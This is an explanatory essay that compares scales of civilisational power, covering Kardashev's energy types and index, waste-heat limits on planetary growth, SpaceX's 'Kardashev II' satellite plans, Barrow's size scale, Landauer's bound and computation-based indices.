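# Scales of civilisational capability, and whether very advanced technology can be told apart from omnipotence

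## What it means to rank power

Scales of civilisational capability rank societies, real or imagined, by how much they can do. The best known dates from 1964, when the Russian astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev sorted possible extraterrestrial civilisations into three types by the energy they use. Later writers ranked civilisations by the smallest things they can manipulate, the information they hold or the operations they can perform. Other notions of great power have no unit of measurement. They include technology so advanced that it is, in the writer Arthur C. Clarke's phrase, "indistinguishable from magic", and omnipotence, which most accounts treat as some form of maximal power.

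All of these notions apply to an imaginary visitor who does things no human being can do, such as curing the dying by touch and moving a mountain overnight. To judge how powerful the visitor is, an engineer might try to work out how much energy it used, while a theologian would more likely ask whether there is anything it could not do. They mean different things by "power".

### Watts and abilities

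In physics, power is the rate at which something uses or gives off energy, measured in watts (joules per second). The world's energy supply in 2025 was 600.3 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), which *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) converts to an average of 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly twenty trillion times as much. This does not mean the Sun can do more than humanity can, because the Sun does not choose whether to shine or do something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) reserves the word "ability" for a power that relates an agent to an action. A glass has no abilities in this sense, although it is disposed to break when struck.

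Even between agents, watts are only a rough guide to capability, because they don't measure what the energy accomplishes. Kardashev's scale counts every watt equally, so a bonfire and a computer that use the same power score the same. Humanity's power use has grown about sixfold since 1950. Gurses estimates that over roughly the same period, the energy needed for an elementary computing operation fell by a factor of about five trillion, from the early electronic computer ENIAC to the supercomputer El Capitan.

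The other sense of power is the ability to bring things about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence*, recent philosophers analyse power as the power to bring about states of affairs, such as a ball's rolling for seven seconds, which either obtain or fail to obtain. According to the entry, no quantity of energy or of options amounts to omnipotence, because an agent might be able to produce infinitely many joules but not control them, and another might be able to move a feather into any of infinitely many positions but not move a heavy boulder. The visitor's energy use, however large, therefore doesn't establish what else the visitor can do.

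### A ladder of possibility

Before asking what a visitor can do, we have to decide what "can" means, because the word has several meanings in ordinary English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten uses of "cannot", each true on some reading. No one can be both a bachelor and married, because of what the words mean. You could not have had different parents, because someone born of different parents would not be you. Nothing can travel faster than light, because that would break a law of nature. You cannot get from London to New York in less than an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. You cannot leave the palace if the doors are locked.

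Some of the ten concern what morality, etiquette or the rules of chess allow. These drop out here, since a powerful agent may well be able to break a promise. The rest suggest a ladder, on which each rung takes in everything below it and adds something:

- What humans can do now, with the tools and knowledge they have.
- What is reachable: physically possible, and attainable by a given agent from its present position, resources and time.
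- What is physically possible: consistent with the laws of nature, whether or not anyone could bring it about from where they stand.
- What is metaphysically possible: possible in the broadest real sense. Other laws of nature may qualify, but your having had different parents does not.
- What is logically possible: free of contradiction, or, in the standard definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives elsewhere, consistent with the laws of logic.
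- Anything at all, including contradictions such as a shapeless cube.

Possible worlds, which are complete ways the world could have been, can show how the middle rungs fit together. Something is metaphysically possible if it happens in at least one possible world, and physically possible if it happens in at least one that obeys the actual laws of nature. It is reachable for an agent if it happens in at least one of these physically possible worlds that the agent could steer towards from its current situation.

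The gap between what a civilisation can reach and what is physically possible resembles a distinction that philosophers illustrate with a tennis player. A trained player at the service line, with racquet and ball, has what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the specific ability to serve. The same player miles from any court has only the general ability. A civilisation might likewise know exactly how to build something but have too little matter within range. The encyclopedia's entry on omnipotence defines power as ability plus opportunity, so general ability alone does not count.

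Philosophers disagree about whether two of the other gaps are real. Necessitarians hold that the laws of nature could not have been different, which would merge the physical rung with the metaphysical one. Sydney Shoemaker argued for this from the nature of properties. If what a property makes things do is essential to it, then nothing could have mass without behaving as things with mass do, and the laws describing that behaviour hold in every possible world. Opponents reply that people can easily conceive of bodies that violate the law of gravitation. Necessitarians answer that such bodies would not have mass but a similar property, called "schmass" in the literature, with slightly different laws. Opponents respond that the absence of schmass would then be a law, and that conceiving of bodies with schmass means conceiving of that law failing.

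The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves the dispute open. If the necessitarians are right, a visitor able to break a law of nature is as impossible as gold with an atomic number other than 79.

Gold is also the usual example of the gap between metaphysical and logical possibility. Its atomic number is 79. The sentence "this gold has atomic number 78" contains no contradiction, and chemists needed experiments to rule it out. But on Saul Kripke's widely accepted view, a substance with atomic number 78 would not be gold. David Chalmers and Frank Jackson accept the example but explain it with a single set of possible worlds and two ways of describing them. If they are right, the logical rung in cases like this one adds descriptions but nothing more for an agent to bring about.

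### Why a scale needs a unit

The ladder ranks power but does not measure it in the realist sense. Michell (2004), in *History and Philosophy of Measurement*, defends the realist view that to measure is to estimate the ratio between a magnitude and a unit, and the ladder has no unit. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, counted any consistent rule for assigning numerals as measurement, but sorted scales by the comparisons they support. The hardness scale for minerals gives only an order. Temperature in centigrade has equal intervals but a conventional zero, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Length and weight have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one object is twice as long or heavy as another.

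The ladder is an ordinal scale, like mineral hardness. It ranks its steps without measuring the distance between them, so it makes no sense to ask whether the step from reachable to physically possible is longer than the one after it. Power in watts is measured on a ratio scale, as length and weight are, and Stevens noted that taking logarithms is strictly proper only on scales of this kind.

Logarithms are hard to avoid here because the numbers spread so widely. Kardashev's own figures run from 4 × 10¹² watts for humanity in 1964 to 4 × 10³⁷ for a civilisation that commands a galaxy. If a line one metre long stood for the galaxy, the line for a single star would be shorter than an atom is wide. A logarithm turns each multiplication by ten into a step of the same size. Carl Sagan wanted such steps because, as Ćirković (2015), in *Kardashev's Classification at 50+*, recounts, Kardashev's types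 lie about ten billion times apart and leave nothing in between. The usual formula today is

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10,

where P is power in watts and K is the Kardashev index. For humanity in 2025 the logarithm is about 13.3, so K comes to 0.73. Each 0.1 on the index stands for a tenfold increase, and humanity would need some 500 times its present power to reach 1.

The index K is easy to misread because its zero, set at one million watts, is a convention, like zero in centigrade. Ratios of K values are therefore not meaningful, although ratios of watts are. A civilisation at K = 2 has ten billion times the power of one at K = 1, not double.

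None of this shows that energy is the right thing to measure. Ćirković defends the choice on practical grounds. Technological civilisations could take too many forms for anyone to search for each one, so astronomers need a crude way to sort them, and telescopes might be able to detect energy use. That is a good reason for astronomers to measure energy use, but a weaker one for somebody who wants to know what the visitor can do.

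### Total and partial orders

Watts are also convenient because any two civilisations can be compared. Mathematicians call an order total when, for any two items, at least one ranks at least as high as the other. In an order that is only partial, some pairs cannot be ranked.

If power is the ability to bring things about, the most natural rule for ranking it is that one agent is at least as powerful as another if it can do everything the other can. This rule gives only a partial order. Suppose one visitor can stop people from ageing but cannot build anything larger than a house, and another can take planets apart but knows no medicine. Neither can do everything the other can, so the rule does not rank them, and learning more about their energy use would not help.

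Economists ran into the same difficulty when they tried to rank people's freedom by the options open to them. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, surveys the attempts. Ranking by inclusion, as in the rule above, leads to "severe incompleteness". Counting the options ranks every pair, but with "profound arbitrariness". Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible axioms together require counting, so it is hard to avoid if one knows nothing about what the options are worth. The example of the agent with the feather shows what is wrong with the resulting ranking. There is also no obvious way to count, since taking a planet apart could be one option or as many options as there are places to put the pieces.

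Foster uses preferences to rank sets of options. If everyone agrees on which outcomes are better, each set can be ranked by its best option, and the order is total again. If preferences differ, one set ranks above another only when it does so under all of them, so some pairs can't be ranked. If every conceivable preference is counted, the ranking reduces to inclusion again. How far the two visitors can be ranked therefore depends on how far people agree about which outcomes are better.

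The same problem affects the idea of a most powerful being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes omnipotence to be overall power that no being could exceed. The entry says such a being need not be able to do everything that every lesser being can, because it may be able to bring about more states of affairs. This again seems to measure power by counting, which is hard to reconcile with the entry's own example of the feather.

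Gurses counts control operations, each of which sets one two-valued feature of matter to a chosen value, whatever its value before. This is a better unit for ranking power, but it only partly solves the problem. Operations that build things, process information, store it and transmit it are not interchangeable, so a civilisation could lead in one class and trail in another.

### Six feats

The table places each of six feats on the lowest rung of the ladder where it seems to belong. Every placement needs an argument, and some are open to dispute.

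| Feat | What it is | Lowest rung |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping human ageing | Keeping an adult's body from declining with the years | Reachable, probably |
| Enclosing a star | Surrounding it with collectors that catch nearly all its light, a "Dyson sphere" | Physically possible; reachable only with far more resources than humanity has |
| Forecasting one town's weather a year ahead | Naming the weather on a given day, reliably and not by luck | Above reachable; perhaps above physically possible |
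| Signalling faster than light | Getting a message somewhere before light could arrive | Metaphysically possible, if the laws of nature could have been different |
| Deciding for every program whether it halts | Telling, without error, whether any given computer program will finish or run for ever | Logically possible for an agent that is not itself a computer program; a contradiction for one that is |
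| Making a stone its maker cannot lift | Producing an object too heavy for whoever produced it | What humans can do now; for a maker that could not fail to be omnipotent, "anything at all" |

Making a stone too heavy for its maker to lift has two places because whether it can be done depends on who attempts it. Any builder can do it by pouring a large enough block of concrete. The description contradicts itself only if the maker can lift every stone and could not lose that power.

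The weather forecast includes the word "reliably" to exclude lucky guesses. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to do so in a thin sense, and so was someone who correctly guesses next year's weather. Philosophers distinguish this from ability with control, and only ability with control is much evidence of a visitor's power.

Three questions follow. What does each scale measure, given that the watts an agent uses can be a poor guide to its abilities? What limits would remain however much technology improved? And what could an observer find out? The last question involves another sense of "cannot", as when a detective says that Fred cannot be the killer because the evidence clears him. This sense depends on what the observer knows and has no rung on the ladder. The people watching the visitor see a cured patient and a mountain in a new place, and that evidence may be compatible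 with several rungs.

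## Ranking civilisations by the energy they use

Kardashev, a radio astronomer, drew up his three types of civilisation in 1964 to help work out how much information a distant civilisation could send by radio and whether anyone on Earth could receive it. According to *The Kardashev scale*, an explainer on Space.com, he mainly used his five-page paper to calculate how powerful a signal would have to be for the receivers of the time to detect it.

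The power available to a civilisation limits how far it can broadcast. If it does not know where its listeners are, it has to transmit in every direction, and the signal spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance, so reaching ten times as far takes a hundred times the power. If the listeners have a 100-metre dish, a broadcast needs about 10¹⁵ watts to reach 1,000 light years, some fifty times the power humanity used in 2025, and roughly 10¹⁸ watts to reach 50,000 light years. A signal between two 300-metre dishes pointed at each other needs only 10⁷ watts to cover 1,000 light years, but the sender has to know where to point.

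Kardashev also estimated how much a civilisation might have to say. He put everything humanity had published by 1964 at 10¹⁴ bits, which is a hundred million publications of a million bits each. A channel carrying a billion bits a second could transmit all of it in about a day. A civilisation with humanity's energy supply in 1964 could not have broadcast such quantities in all directions across the Galaxy, even if it had used every watt it had, but a much richer one could. He therefore sorted civilisations by energy:

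- Type I is close to the level of the Earth in 1964, about 4 × 10¹² watts.
- Type II can harness the energy of its own star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts.
- Type III has energy on the scale of its own galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts.

The radio source CTA-102 varied in strength, and Kardashev suggested that the variation might be deliberate. The SETI Institute's archive entry *Transmission of Information by Extraterrestrial Civilizations* still lists it as a reported detection of a possible Type III civilisation. As Universe Today recounts, astronomers later learned that CTA-102 is a quasar, the bright core of a distant galaxy, and that quasars vary naturally.

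### How Type I changed its meaning

Kardashev used Type I to describe humanity itself. Gurovich (2026), in *Kardashev's Conundrum*, puts world energy use in 1965 at 4.95 × 10¹² watts, so on current estimates humanity had passed the Type I mark by then. People now routinely say that humanity has not reached Type I because they use the term for something much larger, usually all the energy available to a planet.

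The meaning of Type I shifted in two steps. In 1973 Sagan proposed 10¹⁶ watts for his Type 1.0. He gave no reason for the figure, but it spaces his types evenly, at 10¹⁶, 10²⁶ and 10³⁶ watts, with a factor of ten billion between neighbours. Kardashev's own types are spaced unevenly, with a factor of 10¹⁴ between Types I and II and 10¹¹ between Types II and III. Then in 1994 Guillermo Lemarchand described Type I as a civilisation near humanity's present level with an energy capability equal to the sunlight falling on the Earth. But that sunlight amounts to about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, some ten thousand times what humanity was using.

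Sagan's proposal survives as the index K, which put humanity at 0.73 in 2025. He published no equation for it, and the earliest version that anyone seems to have traced is in a Wikipedia article from November 2004. On this index the various marks come out as follows:

| Level | Power (watts) | K |
|---|---|---|
| Kardashev's Type I | 4 × 10¹² | 0.66 |
| Humanity in 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 0.73 |
| Sagan's Type 1.0 | 10¹⁶ | 1.00 |
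| All the sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.12 |
| Kardashev's Type II | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.06 |
| Kardashev's Type III | 4 × 10³⁷ | 3.16 |

K rises slowly as energy use grows. It stood at about 0.58 in 1800, and the thirtyfold increase in power since then has added only 0.15. Errors in energy statistics therefore have little effect on K. Gurovich uses a different accounting method and gets 20.16 trillion watts for 2024, about 6% more than the 2025 figure above, but this changes K by less than 0.003. Large increases in energy use also look small on the scale. A 2023 study described by the CNN journalist Prisco, in *Elon Musk’s plans refer to an idea conceived in the 1960s*, projects a rise from 0.7276 to 0.7449 by 2060, which amounts to about 50% more energy.

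The round numbers also don't always match the descriptions. Ćirković points out that most stars in the Milky Way are dimmer than the Sun. A civilisation that captured all the light of a star a thousand times dimmer would fit Kardashev's description of Type II exactly, but its K would be 1.76.

### Kardashev's forecast and the heat problem

Kardashev assumed that a civilisation's power use grows by 1% a year. Type II has 10¹⁴ times the power of Type I, so the number of years t must satisfy 1.01ᵗ = 10¹⁴. That gives

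t = ln(10¹⁴) / ln(1.01) = 32.24 / 0.00995 ≈ 3,240 years,

which he rounded to 3,200. He put Type III at about 5,800 years.

A civilisation cannot reach Type III in 5,800 years, because the Galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across and nobody can get more than 5,800 light years from home in that time. The projection assumes that energy use grows by a steady percentage, which would eventually require the civilisation to expand faster than light. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) cites estimates of ten million to a billion years for settling the whole Galaxy.

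Growth on a planet runs into trouble much earlier, because nearly all the energy a civilisation uses ends up as heat. This has nothing to do with carbon dioxide, and clean fusion power would cause it just as coal does. The planet has to radiate the extra heat into space, and it can only do so by becoming warmer. Balbi and Lingam derive the warming ΔT from a simple energy balance:

ΔT / T₀ = [1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) S)]^(1/4) − 1

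Here Q is the waste heat per square metre of the planet's surface, and S is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre for the Earth. A is the share of sunlight the planet reflects, about 0.3, and T₀ is the temperature without the waste heat, 288 kelvin or about 15 °C.

Waste heat now comes to about 0.04 watts per square metre, which is negligible beside the 2.7 from the human-made greenhouse effect. At 20 watts per square metre, the formula gives a warming of about 6 °C. Balbi and Lingam, drawing on ecological models, treat this as possibly enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity. Over the whole surface of the Earth, 20 watts per square metre comes to 10¹⁶ watts, which is Sagan's Type 1.0. A civilisation that reached that level by burning fuel or fusing hydrogen on its home planet would therefore warm the planet by about 6 °C. If energy use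 grows by 1% a year from 2025, this would happen in some 630 years, and at 2% in about 320. Cutting waste heat to a tenth would delay it by only another 230 years at 1% growth.

Balbi and Lingam conclude that if energy use grows exponentially at around 1% a year, a planet becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of that growth, and that a civilisation confined to an Earth-like planet can get no higher than K = 0.85 to 0.9. This ceiling looks too low by their own formula. At K = 0.9, waste heat is about 2 watts per square metre, which is less than greenhouse gases already add, and it warms the planet by 0.6 °C. In the formula, serious damage comes at K = 1.0, and warming reaches 42 °C, when the planet could start losing its water, at about K = 1.09. The formula leaves out changes in the atmosphere that could make the warming worse, so the true limit may be somewhat lower,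 but K = 1 is a better guess than 0.85.

Solar power heats the planet less, because much of the sunlight that a dark panel absorbs would have warmed the ground anyway. The only extra heat comes from sunlight that the planet would otherwise have reflected, which is at most 30% of the power collected. Heat still limits solar power, though. A civilisation that covered the whole Earth with perfect panels would reach K = 1.12, and by the same formula the planet would warm by about 27 °C.

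Balbi and Lingam see three possible outcomes: the civilisation keeps growing and dies out, stops growing, or moves its energy use into space, where it can spread the heat over a much larger area. They mention that it might also shade the planet or move it into a wider orbit. It could go much beyond K = 1 only by expanding into space, so a Type II civilisation would have to operate there on an enormous scale.

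### Criticisms of the scale

The most common complaint is that the scale measures how much energy a civilisation uses, not what it achieves with it. Ćirković gives an extreme example from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, a civilisation whose members have all moved into a virtual world run on tiny, very efficient computers. They could carry out engineering on the scale of a planetary system but never do. Their K would be minute, yet the visitor who moves mountains might come from such a civilisation.

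A low K shows very little about what a civilisation can do. A high K does show some ability, because a civilisation that uses 10²⁶ watts must be able to build and run whatever collects that power.

Ćirković accepts that the scale fails in such cases, but still defends it as a tool for astronomers because one Type III civilisation would be easier to find than a million civilisations like ours.

Gurovich would rather repair the scale. He divides the world's power use by the number of calculations per second that computers on the Bitcoin network perform, which gives joules per calculation. Between 2009 and 2024, world power use changed by about 30%, while the network's calculation rate grew by a factor of nearly 10¹⁴. Changes in the ratio therefore almost entirely reflect changes in the Bitcoin industry, and the ratio is undefined for a civilisation without Bitcoin. Scales based on information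 and computation address the same complaint more directly.

Another objection is that Kardashev treated growth as the natural path. Gurovich tested his assumption of 1% growth a year against world energy data for 1965 to 2024 and found average growth of 2.01%. At that rate, humanity would match the Sun's output around the year 3550, much sooner than Kardashev thought. But linear growth, with the same 244 billion watts added every year, fits the data equally well, and matching the Sun's output would then take 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years, over a hundred thousand times the age of the universe.

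Gurovich concludes that Type II is out of reach because linear growth would take too long and waste heat rules out exponential growth. This goes further than the evidence. Sixty years of data from one civilisation are not enough to distinguish linear from exponential growth, so they give no reason to prefer the slower forecast. The heat limit applies to a planet, and Gurovich concedes that expansion into space could restore exponential growth. The data do show that forecasts over thousands of years deserve little confidence.

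A civilisation may not keep growing. Of ten scenarios for the next thousand years that Jacob Haqq-Misra and colleagues worked out, four have continued growth, three are stable, two end in collapse and one oscillates. The astronomer Jason Wright, whom Prisco interviewed, answers that Sagan's version of the scale needs no theory of history because it only measures how much energy a species uses. That seems right, and it means that a civilisation at K = 0.9 need not be on its way to 1.

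Types IV and V have no agreed definitions. Sagan saw no place for a Type IV, which he said would talk only to itself. One later proposal puts it at 10⁴⁶ watts, within a factor of about a hundred of the light output of the observable universe. Ćirković defines it as a civilisation that manages all the resources within its cosmological horizon, and adds a Type V that manages the multiverse, for which no one has a figure in watts. A Type IV may not be a single civilisation in any useful sense, since cosmic expansion would eventually cut its parts off from one another. Zoltán Galántai proposed a Type IV in 2004 and argued that we should not hope to detect it. Three years later he abandoned Kardashev's classification and ranked civilisations by the size of the disasters they could survive.

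### Looking for the waste heat

A civilisation has to get rid of its waste heat, which astronomers could detect. The collectors of a Dyson sphere, which the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960, would absorb starlight and re-emit the energy as infrared radiation, so the star would look unusually faint in visible light and unusually bright in infrared.

Richard Carrigan's 2009 search used data covering 96% of the sky and could detect a complete Dyson sphere around a Sun-like star out to about 1,000 light years. A search of 5 million stars, published in 2024, found seven candidates. Even if all seven were real, that would be about one star in 700,000. Prisco reported in July 2026 that astronomers were following up the candidates with the James Webb Space Telescope, and Wright called them very interesting but possibly false positives. According to Gurovich, no search has yet confirmed a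 Type II civilisation.

To find Type III civilisations, astronomers look at whole galaxies. In 1999 James Annis found no obvious case among 137 galaxies. In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues examined about 100,000 galaxies and found no sign of a civilisation that turned more than 85% of its galaxy's starlight into mid-infrared radiation. Dust makes infrared searches difficult because it also absorbs starlight and glows in infrared.

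A civilisation that used a tenth of the Milky Way's light would have K = 3.0 and could still have escaped a search with an 85% threshold. The surveys are therefore much stronger evidence against civilisations that use nearly all their galaxy's light than against those that use some of it.

### SpaceX and "Kardashev II"

In January 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for a licence to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres for AI. It described them as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", a phrase that appears in the opening paragraph of the FCC's notice inviting public comment, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Phillips (2026), in *The Phrase Elon Musk Slipped Into SpaceX's IPO Documents That Sounds Like*, reports that the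 company's share prospectus also names Type II as its goal.

In SpaceX's statement on buying his AI firm xAI, reprinted in SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI*, Musk imagines launching a million tons of satellites a year. At 100 kilowatts of computing power per ton, this would add 100 gigawatts annually. The satellites launched each year would capture about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the Sun's output and raise humanity's K by 0.0002. On Gurovich's straight line, world power use already grows by more than 200 gigawatts a year.

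heise online's *Elon Musk merges SpaceX with xAI* quotes Musk on eventually launching a terawatt a year, ten times as much. According to Phillips, the prospectus describes plans for up to a petawatt (10¹⁵ watts) of AI satellites, built with the help of factories on the Moon and technology that does not yet exist. Even that would bring K only to 0.9, short of Sagan's Type 1.0.

The orbits in the application also limit how much power the satellites could collect. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a reply to objectors, gives a sample layout of 998,240 satellites, and none of the company's planned orbits is higher than 2,000 kilometres. A disc wide enough to cover the Earth and everything up to that height would catch about 3 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, less than a billionth of the Sun's output. However many satellites SpaceX put there, K could not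 rise much above 1.15, and reaching Type II would require collectors around the Sun.

Calling the satellites a "first step" is still defensible if the phrase describes direction. Wright told Prisco that they are technically a step towards Type II. They would also release their heat in space, as in the third of Balbi and Lingam's futures. The planetary physicist Philip Metzger, formerly of NASA, has long argued for moving industry off the Earth and thinks factories on the Moon could start a civilisation on the scale of the solar system within 20 to 70 years.

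Using the whole output of the Sun would take almost 4 × 10²¹ tons of satellites at Musk's 100 kilowatts per ton, more than half the mass of the Earth. Wright calls the project neither realistic nor desirable. He says it would need more material than the asteroid belt contains and could alter the structure of the solar system and the Earth's habitability.

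## Ranking by size, information and operations

In his 1998 book *Impossibility*, the English cosmologist John Barrow ranked civilisations by the smallest things they can manipulate. He argued that large things take huge amounts of energy to manipulate and that humanity had found it more practical to work on small ones.

### From buildings to space and time

Barrow's levels are labelled "minus" because they go from larger objects to smaller ones. He named an object for each level but gave no sizes. Vidal (2011), in *Black Holes*, added the lengths in the table.

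| Level | What the civilisation can manipulate | Examples | Length (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-minus | Objects of its own size | Building, mining | 1 |
| II-minus | Genes | Genetic engineering, replacing parts of the body | 10⁻⁷ |
| III-minus | Molecules and chemical bonds | New materials | 10⁻⁹ |
| IV-minus | Single atoms | Atomic-scale machines, complex artificial life | 10⁻¹¹ |
| V-minus | Atomic nuclei | Engineering protons and neutrons | 10⁻¹⁵ |
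| VI-minus | Elementary particles | Organised structures of quarks and leptons | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Ω-minus | Space and time | Changing their basic structure | 10⁻³⁵ |

Estimates of where humanity stands differ. Barrow thought it had long been at I-minus, had reached II-minus "in several respects" and had only just entered IV-minus. He also described it as struggling to maintain V-minus, citing nuclear power and nuclear explosions. Ćirković's review, as Gurses quotes it, puts humanity lower, at about II-minus. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review by Vidal and colleagues of possible signs of alien technology, describes humanity as having tools down to the nanoscale but almost no mastery below it. Gurses gives the highest rating, VI-minus, because physicists can set the spin of a single electron in the laboratory.

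These estimates span five levels, mainly because "manipulate" has no fixed meaning. Gurses proposes that a civilisation holds a level when it can set some feature of that level's object to a value it chooses. A nuclear reactor fails this test, since it changes nuclei in bulk without choosing a state for each one. The test is clearer than Barrow's wording but more lenient. Barrow asked for "organized complexity among populations of elementary particles" at VI-minus, and setting one electron's spin falls well short of that.

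Vidal combined Barrow's scale with Kardashev's, giving each civilisation two labels. One that used the energy of a star and could manipulate space and time would be KII-BΩ. He suggested that astronomers may already have seen such civilisations among the binary systems in which a dense object draws gas from a companion star. *The Search for Technosignatures* mentions the idea but notes that standard astrophysics already explains many observations of these systems, and that nobody has yet devised tests to distinguish the two explanations.

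The two scales are not independent. Reaching very small lengths can take a lot of energy, as particle accelerators show, and *The Search for Technosignatures* suggests that a civilisation may move up both scales together.

### Counting bits

Carl Sagan added a scale for stored information in 1973. The letter A stands for a million bits, and each later letter stands for ten times as many as the one before. He estimated that humanity stores 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵ bits, which would make it I or J, although he wrote its combined type as 0.7 H.

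Robert Gray later replaced the letters with a number, (log₁₀ N − 6) / 10 for N bits, which follows the same pattern as the Kardashev index. Gurses puts humanity's current store at about 10²³ bits, which scores 1.7. Storing one bit in every atom of the Earth would score 4.4. Gray added similar scales for population and for the mass of everything a civilisation has built. Humanity scores about 1 for population and about 0.75 for mass.

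Almost any quantity can serve as a scale for civilisations. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) suggests ranking them by the top speed of their spacecraft or the intelligence of their machines. On the intelligence scale, a Type I civilisation would have machines as intelligent as one person, and a Type II civilisation would have machines as intelligent as a whole planet's population.

The number of bits a civilisation stores is a poor measure of what it does with them. A library that nobody opens scores as highly as one of the same size in constant use. Measuring activity requires counting changes to bits, and physics sets a minimum energy for some of those changes.

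### The least heat from erasing a bit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found this minimum in 1961. A box containing a single gas molecule can store one bit, which is 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right half. Erasing the bit means making sure the molecule ends up on the left, wherever it started.

A piston can do this by moving slowly from the right-hand wall to the middle. The molecule keeps bouncing off it and so resists with an average pressure of kT/V, where V is the volume, T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Adding up the work needed to halve the volume gives

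W = kT ln 2,

where ln 2 is about 0.69. The temperature stays the same throughout, so the molecule has no more energy at the end than at the start. All of the work therefore leaves the box as heat.

A better machine could not avoid releasing this heat. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements a system might be in. Before the erasure the molecule could have been in either half of the box, and afterwards it can be in only one, so the entropy of the box falls by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. Releasing heat Q at temperature T raises it by Q/T, so Q must be at least kT ln 2.

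Landauer's bound, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit, is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A logic gate in a modern chip uses over 200,000 times as much energy each time it switches. In 2012 Bérut and colleagues tested the bound by pushing a microscopic bead into one of two traps. The more slowly they did this, the closer the heat released came to the bound.

Refrigeration does not avoid the bound. A chip in a freezer can erase bits with less heat, but the freezer has to pump that heat out into a warmer room, and the total energy needed is at least kT ln 2 per bit, where T is the temperature of the room. The minimum rises with temperature. *From Earthbound to Stars* (Jiang and Das, 2025) considers a diamond computer built around a star and running at about 1,000 kelvin, for which the minimum is more than three times the room-temperature figure.

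The bound applies only when the machine has no record of the bit's old value. A machine with a record can flip the bit with no minimum energy use, although it will eventually have to erase the record. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can avoid erasure during a calculation by keeping every step reversible, so its logic has no minimum energy requirement.

### Sharma's cognitive Kardashev scale

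Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, asks how much computing each of Kardashev's types could support. The answer is a product of three numbers:

C = f × P × η

Here P is the civilisation's power, f is the fraction it spends on computing, and η is the number of operations its computers perform per joule. The operations are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Sharma also divides the result by 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, a middling estimate for the human brain, to express it in "brain-equivalents". If all power goes to computing, the results are as follows:

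| Civilisation | Power (watts) | FLOP per second | Brain-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity in 2025 | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10⁹ |
| Type I | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁸ | 10¹² |
| Type II | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10³⁸ | 3.8 × 10²² |
| Type III | 4 × 10³⁷ | 4 × 10⁴⁹ | 4 × 10³³ |

Every row assumes 10¹² FLOP per joule, which Sharma considers realistic for AI hardware in 2026 once data movement, cooling and idle time are included. That is reasonable for humanity today, but a civilisation able to capture its star's whole output would probably have better chips. The lower rows show what today's chips could do with that much power.

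The brain-equivalents are even rougher, because published estimates for the brain range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, depending on which events in it count as operations. Sharma offers the unit for comparison and does not claim that 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would reproduce a mind. Together, all the uncertainties could make the figures wrong by a factor of 30 to 100.

Sharma's main conclusion holds despite errors of that size. Computing suited to AI came to between 1.8 × 10²¹ and 1.1 × 10²² FLOP per second in 2024, and humanity's whole energy supply could support roughly 2,000 to 11,000 times as much. A Type I civilisation that spent only 1% of its power on computing would have about one brain-equivalent for each of ten billion people. Sharma stresses that we cannot tell from these averages who would get to use the computers.

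One of Sharma's forecasts would bring computing close to Landauer's bound. If the computing behind the largest AI training runs grew tenfold every year until 2035, it would increase a billionfold. Sharma allows for a hundredfold to thousandfold increase in energy, so efficiency would have to reach 10¹⁸ or 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. At room temperature the bound allows 3.5 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule, and one FLOP normally involves many of them. With only 16 erasures per FLOP, the ceiling would be about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Sharma therefore treats this forecast as a stress test rather than a prediction.

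### Gurses's count of operations

Gurses extends the same idea from arithmetic to anything that sets matter to a chosen state, and so can place a printing press, a computer and a living cell on one scale. If a civilisation commands P watts and each control operation (the setting of a single two-valued feature) costs ε joules, the most it can perform per second is

Ω = P / ε.

(This Ω is a rate and has no connection with Barrow's Ω-minus.) To get an index with manageable numbers, Gurses takes logarithms and adds two terms:

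Ξ = K + B, where B = (1/10) log₁₀(ε₀ / ε).

K is the Kardashev index. B measures efficiency by comparing the energy used per operation with a reference energy, ε₀, of 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. This is Landauer's minimum at 2.725 kelvin, the temperature of the cosmic microwave background (faint radiation left over from the early universe). Gurses chose this temperature because a civilisation normally gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, which it can do only while its radiators are warmer than the background. An operation that uses ε₀ has B = 0, and each tenfold increase in energy per operation lowers B by 0.1.

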